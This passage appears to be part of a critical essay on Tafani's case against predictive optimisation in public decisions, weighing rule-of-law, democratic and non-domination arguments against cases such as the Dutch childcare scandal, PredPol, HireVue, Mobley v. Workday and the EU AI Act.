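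Hans de Zwart, in *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*, comes close to endorsing this solution. He argues that public institutions should prefer systems that apply explicit rules to systems that derive their decisions from examples, especially when the stakes are high. He finds it promising that researchers can sometimes reduce a complex model to a few simple rules. He also cautions that rule-based algorithms may not be fully legitimate either, partly because human behaviour is fundamentally unpredictable.

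Tafani could reply that a fixed public formula is no longer predictive optimisation. This has some basis, since very simple models are borderline cases under Wang and colleagues' definition. But the reply would make her second premise, that redesign cannot fix predictive optimisation, true by definition, because any system that redesign fixed would no longer count as predictive optimisation. It would also not settle whether a court may use a short, public risk formula.

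The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha gives a more substantial reason for caution in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2024). "Rule by law" is the use of law as an instrument of power, which keeps the appearance of legality while the law stops protecting people. Smuha argues that public authorities can drift into this by automating decisions, even when a programmer has written every rule by hand. Belgian law, for instance, lets migrants apply for a residence permit in "exceptional circumstances". Legislators left the phrase open so that officials could handle unforeseen situations, but a programmer has to decide in advance which circumstances count.

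Smuha (2024), in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the same book, lists five features of algorithmic rule by law:

- Applying the law becomes a technical exercise.
- Coders make choices of interpretation that hardly anyone sees.
- Officials lose nearly all their discretion.
- It becomes harder to hold anyone to account for how the law is applied.
- The shared infrastructure makes the whole legal system vulnerable, for example to a later government with worse intentions.

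Publishing the West Dakota formula would make the coders' choices visible, but it would not restore discretion. A learner who got her points while rushing an injured passenger to hospital needs an official who can set the formula aside. An appeal that only checks whether the points were added correctly would not help her. A right of appeal must therefore include the power to make exceptions, which makes outcomes a little less predictable again. Smuha regards this tension between rules and discretion as inherent in the rule of law.

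She agrees with Tafani that applying the law to people for what they could do, based on loose correlations with similar profiles, erodes the law's authority. But her claim is narrower. She chose her examples because they pose a risk, and says they show only that such systems *can* harm the rule of law, so some may not.

### The democratic claim

Tafani also argues that the systems are anti-democratic. She says the people should decide what counts as a family, a dangerous gathering or a trustworthy migrant at the border, and that predictive optimisation leaves these decisions to a machine. This claim needs its own argument because, in Zolo's view, a state can respect the rule of law and still be an oligarchy or a technocracy.

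Some of her examples support the argument better than others. Statutes usually define a family, so a model's output would determine what counts as one only if an agency let it override them. "Trustworthy migrant" is a much stronger example, because no statute could list everything that makes someone trustworthy, and a border agency might well use a score to decide.

The main objection to her claim is that a legislature could choose what the model predicts. Josh Simons, a political theorist and Labour MP, argues in *Algorithms for the People* that designing a model forces an institution to state goals it had previously left vague, which opens them to public debate. A 2024 review of the book in Boston Review goes further and warns against comparing algorithms with an idealised human caseworker. Child-welfare officials in the United States badly harmed poor families long before they had software,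 and keeping the old system is also a political choice.

This is a fair criticism of Tafani, who says little about how officials made decisions before these systems were used. But a vote on the target leaves other choices open. The legislators of West Dakota could vote to reduce accidents, but the developers trained the model on speeding violations because accidents were too rare, and neighbourhood affected the predictions because of the training data. Legislators could vote on those details too if the formula were short enough to read. The democratic objection therefore applies strongly to a complex model that an agency buys from a vendor, but only weakly to a points formula that a parliament has debated and passed.

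### Freedom as non-domination

In her conclusion, Tafani says that people lose freedom "understood as the absence of domination", an idea she takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it to hurt them, as with a slave who has a kind master. This explains why Tafani isn't reassured by evidence that a system does little harm.

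The idea of non-domination also fills a gap in Tafani's argument. Zolo remarks that in the theory of the rule of law, only arbitrary acts of the state count as a threat, and not the misuse of power by private parties. His principles therefore hardly apply to banks and employers, which can still dominate people in Pettit's sense. But non-domination is a republican idea, and many liberals define freedom as the absence of interference. They could accept everything Tafani says about domination and still deny that she has shown a conflict with liberalism.

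Pettit considers power arbitrary when the people subject to it have no control over it. A judge has enormous power over a defendant, but she has to give reasons, and a higher court can overrule her. So whether a predictive system dominates people depends largely on whether they can contest its decisions. De Zwart makes this argument in more detail than Tafani does. He says that when a system learns from examples, officials and citizens have no shared knowledge of why it decided as it did, political questions turn into technical ones, and meaningful contestation is practically impossible. A rejected teenager in West Dakota, for example, may appeal but does not know what to dispute.

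How much this matters also depends on whether people can go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that job applicants can usually try another employer with different criteria, while a defendant faces a single court. People also lose that option when one private body controls access, as with the standardised tests that American universities require.

### A perfectly accurate system

Tafani argues separately that the systems don't work and that they violate rights. She says, for instance, that software for spotting criminals by their faces would conflict with anti-discrimination law, even leaving aside that it doesn't work. This raises the question of how much of her argument would remain if the predictions were perfect.

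Suppose that every applicant whom West Dakota rejects would have had an accident within the year. Families still could not plan, and rejected applicants still would not know why the state had turned them down, so the objections from legal certainty and non-domination would still hold. The objection from equality would be much weaker, because the state would be treating two applicants differently on the grounds that one of them was going to have an accident.

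Whether the state was treating people as things would depend on how it used the prediction. Refusing a licence to someone who is certain to crash seems reasonable, and may save her life. Jailing someone for a crime she has not yet committed is different, even if the prediction is certain, because it punishes her before she has made the choice that would deserve punishment. It also takes away her chance to change her mind. If the state told her what it had foreseen, she might decide against the crime, which would make the prediction false. A system that predicts free choices perfectly may therefore have to keep its predictions from the people they concern, which is hard to reconcile with the openness that legal certainty requires.

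Real systems are far from perfect, and the people they misclassify have a further grievance that does not depend on any theory of persons and things. If a court jailed everyone the model flagged in the earlier example of missed court dates, most of them could complain that the court had punished them for something they were never going to do.

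## Welfare, policing and hiring, and the case for a ban

Tafani mentions welfare, policing and hiring mostly in passing and examines no single system in detail. Better-documented cases exist in all three fields, but several fall outside the strict definition of predictive optimisation, which requires machine learning, a forecast and a decision about the person whose future the model forecasts. A ban that used this definition would not cover those cases.

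### Welfare

On welfare, Tafani borrows a phrase from Philip Alston, who reported on the "digital welfare state" in 2019 as the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty. She writes that using machine learning for decisions that matter in people's lives amounts to creating "almost human rights-free zones". Alston had said that the big technology companies operate in such a zone, and that this was especially worrying when they design and run parts of the welfare state. Regulating the companies better could answer his complaint, but Tafani applies the phrase to the use of the systems, whoever runs them.

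The best-known welfare case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Tafani doesn't discuss in the article. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for their risk of being incorrect. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. According to Wang and colleagues, 30,000 parents were falsely accused of fraud, and some ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data that the parents couldn't correct. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

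Wang and colleagues call the Dutch model predictive, but they also say its purpose was to detect fraud. Spotting an error in a form is different from forecasting what somebody will do. The model arguably did some forecasting, because Dutch parents receive the benefit in advance, based on an estimate of their income, and a correct claim can turn out wrong later in the year. But the model mostly flagged existing errors, so it is at best a borderline case of prediction.

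The model caused only part of the damage. For years the tax authority made parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and the courts upheld this, which shows that a strict reading of a published law can ruin people too. The Dutch data protection regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, without needing a special law on prediction.

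*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025) describes the city's attempt to build a better system. The city's model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications for whether they needed investigating. Its developers chose a type of model that people can inspect, gave it 15 facts about each applicant, and left out nationality and gender. A council of welfare recipients opposed the project, as did Hans de Zwart, who has argued that such systems dominate people. The first version wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, so the developers adjusted the training data. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The city dropped the model, which also did no better than the caseworkers.

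Smart Check, like the Dutch tax model, looks for errors in applications, so it fits the strict definition no better. Its failure supports the view that technical repairs often disappoint, since its developers took more care than most, but it doesn't show that repair is impossible. The city abandoned the model because it performed badly, and didn't decide whether using it meant treating applicants as things.

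The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses in child-maltreatment cases, clearly meets the definition of predictive optimisation. When somebody reports a family, the tool predicts outcomes such as whether the child will be in foster care within two years, and staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. Wang and colleagues report that the tool's creators first compared its accuracy to a mammogram's. The creators later found that their estimates were too optimistic because of data leakage, where a model learns from information it should not have had. The tool also has records of parents who use public services but not of parents who pay for therapy privately, so it may partly be predicting poverty. A glitch once distorted some of the scores, and the families had no way of finding out. Oregon stopped using a similar tool after journalists reported on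 racial bias in Allegheny's.

### Policing

Tafani argues that police and citizens may share an understanding of "reasonable suspicion", but that predictive software leads officers to stop people for reasons that those people cannot know in advance and that nobody can explain to them afterwards.

As evidence that such software fails, she cites a 2023 test by Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology. They examined 23,631 predictions that PredPol made in 2018 about where particular types of crime were likely in Plainfield, New Jersey. Police had not patrolled any of the places in these predictions, so officers could not have scared the offenders away. Fewer than 100 of the predictions, under 0.5%, matched a crime in the police reports.

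The figure would show that PredPol predicts nothing only if picking areas at random did as well. Crime is rare in a given small area on a given shift, so even a good forecast will usually be wrong. If a typical area had a burglary on one shift in 2,000, a hit rate of one in 200 would be ten times better than chance. But a low hit rate matters a great deal for what officers may do when they arrive. Driving down a quiet street does little harm, whereas an officer who stops a pedestrian because of the forecast will almost always have stopped somebody for nothing. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the predictions, and they cancelled the service.

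PredPol falls outside the strict definition because it forecasts where crime will occur rather than individual behaviour. It fits Tafani's argument about stops only loosely, since the officer still chooses whom to stop. Her argument applies better to lists of people, such as the one Chicago's police used to score individuals on their risk of being involved in a shooting. Chicago abandoned that list in 2019.

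The European Union's AI Act distinguishes people from places in much the same way. Since February 2025 it has banned the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Forecasts of where burglaries will happen are generally still legal, so someone could still encounter an officer because of a correlation that neither of them understands.

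### Hiring

Tafani's hiring example is software that scans applicants' faces. She says it revives physiognomy, the old belief that faces reveal character. Her source is a 2019 Washington Post article about HireVue, though she doesn't name the company. HireVue's software scored recorded interviews, partly on the applicant's facial expressions.

HireVue meets the strict definition because it predicts how well an applicant will do the job. Wang and colleagues note that its target variable depends on the job: sales for a sales representative, staying a year for a flight attendant, clients' ratings for a tutor. Published AUCs for its models run from 0.68 to 0.81. At the lower figure, the model ranks the weaker of two people above the stronger about one time in three. This accuracy is well above chance, but someone who does well on the target may still be a bad employee, such as a salesman who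 is rude to customers. HireVue also trains its models on people the employer has already hired, so nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done.

A public outcry changed HireVue's practices more than the law did. The company stopped selling the face analysis in 2021, but it still sells automated assessments based on video interviews and games. It released an audit in 2020 but required anyone downloading it to agree not to copy or distribute the contents.

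*Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit that Tafani doesn't mention, is the largest test so far of what existing law can do. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's recruitment software turned him down for more than 100 positions. In 2024 the court allowed his case to proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday did not count as an employment agency but could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to sue together for age discrimination.

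The plaintiffs have won most of the arguments since then. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants can sue over practices that disadvantage older people, even if no one intended to discriminate, as HR Dive (2026) reports. In June she let claims under California law go ahead. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies all the claims and says its tools look only at qualifications.

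No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify further classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these people, and that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison would be stronger with rejection rates, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

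Workday's tools may also fall outside the strict definition. The company says that one compares a CV with a job posting and another measures how well an application fits the vacancy. If so, neither forecasts anything. A second Californian case is closer to what Tafani criticises, since the plaintiffs say that the company Eightfold AI ranks applicants by their "likelihood of success".

### What the AI Act bans and what it postpones

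The AI Act bans some practices and imposes duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems. These duties include managing risks, checking data quality and keeping a human in charge. In 2026 the EU postponed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties have not changed but will apply to the main high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

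| Use of AI | Position in the EU in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will offend, from profiling alone | Banned |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting offending with the help of other evidence | High-risk; duties from December 2027 |
| Deciding who is eligible for public benefits | High-risk; duties from December 2027 |
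| Screening job applicants | High-risk; duties from December 2027 |
| Forecasting where crimes will happen | Generally neither banned nor high-risk |

Some disclosure rules did take effect in August 2026, but they mainly concern people who deal with an AI system directly, such as chatbot users, and do little for an applicant whose CV a program has ranked. The same reform also banned non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. It did not introduce a general ban on predicting what individuals will do.

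### A ban or a burden of proof

Tafani thinks that regulation of this kind does not address the underlying problem. In her comparison with the despot, people have lost their freedom even if he is benevolent. She was more hopeful in 2023, when she called the assessment of fundamental rights in the draft Act a step in the right direction.

The comparison works for a self-assessment that nobody outside the institution can enforce. It is less fair to the Act as a whole, which does more than require assessments. On Pettit's view, a rejected applicant's freedom depends on whether the law gives her some control over the decision. The Act's right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions could help her, but a risk assessment in a company's files probably would not.

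Tafani's other objection comes from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who points out that someone can violate a right without doing any harm. Police who secretly read a woman's letters violate her privacy even if they find nothing and she never hears about it. Tafani concludes that under the Act, institutions can violate fundamental rights with impunity as long as they foresee no harm.

A Dutch court took a similar view of rights in 2020, when it struck down the law behind SyRI, a government system that combined data from many agencies to flag possible benefit fraud. The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had injured anyone in particular. But the court reached its decision by weighing the intrusion into private life against the purpose of the law, and it found too little openness and too few safeguards. European law allows states to limit most rights if the limit is proportionate,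 and harm and accuracy matter in judging whether it is. Hildebrandt's point shows that regulators are wrong to look only for injuries, but it does not show that every use of prediction violates a right.

Frank Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri propose something between the Act and a ban. As Tafani describes it, their "unlawfulness by default" would make a high-risk system illegal until the company proves that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Governments already treat new medicines in much the same way. Wang and colleagues also put the burden of proof on developers, but they would demand more of a system that imposes a burden, such as jail, than of one that offers an opportunity, such as a university place.

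In the Workday case, applicants have to prove that software they never saw scored and disadvantaged them, while Workday and its customers control most of the records. Under unlawfulness by default, the burden would have been on Workday to prove its case before selling the software. The proposal's weakness is that somebody must judge the proof, and companies are good at producing favourable figures, as Epic did for its sepsis tool. Tafani could add that proof of accuracy doesn't answer the objection about despots. But a requirement that people can correct decisions does partly answer it.

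Regulators argue that duties should be graded because risks differ. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating systems according to the risks they pose. Because Tafani's ban covers only serious decisions, it would not apply to the travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday. It might well apply to Georgia State's advising programme, which helped more students graduate. Some critics think even the present duties go too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the postponement has only delayed the problem.

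The postponement gives Tafani a practical argument that she did not have in 2024. The graded duties have been delayed, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were not ready, while the bans, which need no such standards, have applied since February 2025.

A ban needs a boundary, and the strict definition of predictive optimisation would be easy to get round. A vendor that now predicts job performance could sell much the same ranking as a measure of how well a CV matches the vacancy. A ban based on that definition would also miss PredPol and probably the Dutch tax model. Lawmakers could instead forbid serious decisions based on criteria that the person affected cannot discover, whether or not the system forecasts anything. That rule would follow from Tafani's argument about legal certainty, but it would permit a short, published risk formula.

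Advertising law is an easier remedy, and it is already in force. Tafani quotes a 2023 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that claims about an AI product are deceptive if they lack scientific support. The agency gave trustworthy predictions of human behaviour as an example of what computers cannot generally do. Advertising law could stop a vendor from exaggerating, but it could not stop a county from using a tool it built itself.

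### What would replace a banned system

Wang and colleagues think the answer affects whether a system is legitimate. They allow that an imperfect system may be acceptable if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause other serious harms, but Tafani makes no such exception.

Published rules are the most familiar replacement. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, officials prioritised people by categories, such as age groups and health workers, though they could have ranked everyone by predicted risk of death. Wang and colleagues point out that people could see roughly when their turn would come and could argue about the order. Health workers came early partly because the public thought they deserved it, a consideration that a model of mortality would have left out. Officials still used prediction when they put older people first, because age predicts death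 from the disease. In the 2023 letter, Tafani also favours explicit models with interpretable variables wherever people are entitled to an explanation.

Going back to human judgement has its own risks. Amsterdam's caseworkers did as well as the model, but Dutch tax officials also used their judgement when they pursued innocent parents. A recruiter who skims 300 CVs rarely gives reasons either. A ban that only removed the software would still leave many rejected people without reasons.

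Partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance, suit some of these decisions better. Suppose a city receives 10,000 benefit applications, 5% of them seriously wrong, and has the staff to check 1,000. Random checks would find about 50 of the bad applications and subject about 950 honest people to investigation. A model twice as good as chance would find 100, which is a real gain, but the city would still investigate 900 honest people. Random checks would also avoid investigating the same kinds of people year after year.

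An employer could likewise publish its minimum requirements and pick 20 people to interview at random from the 300 applicants who meet them. It would lose any useful information in the ranking, which could be a lot with an AUC of 0.81. Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries are suitable for bail, where equal treatment matters more. Courts would have to use a judge's assessment or a short public formula, or detain fewer people before trial.
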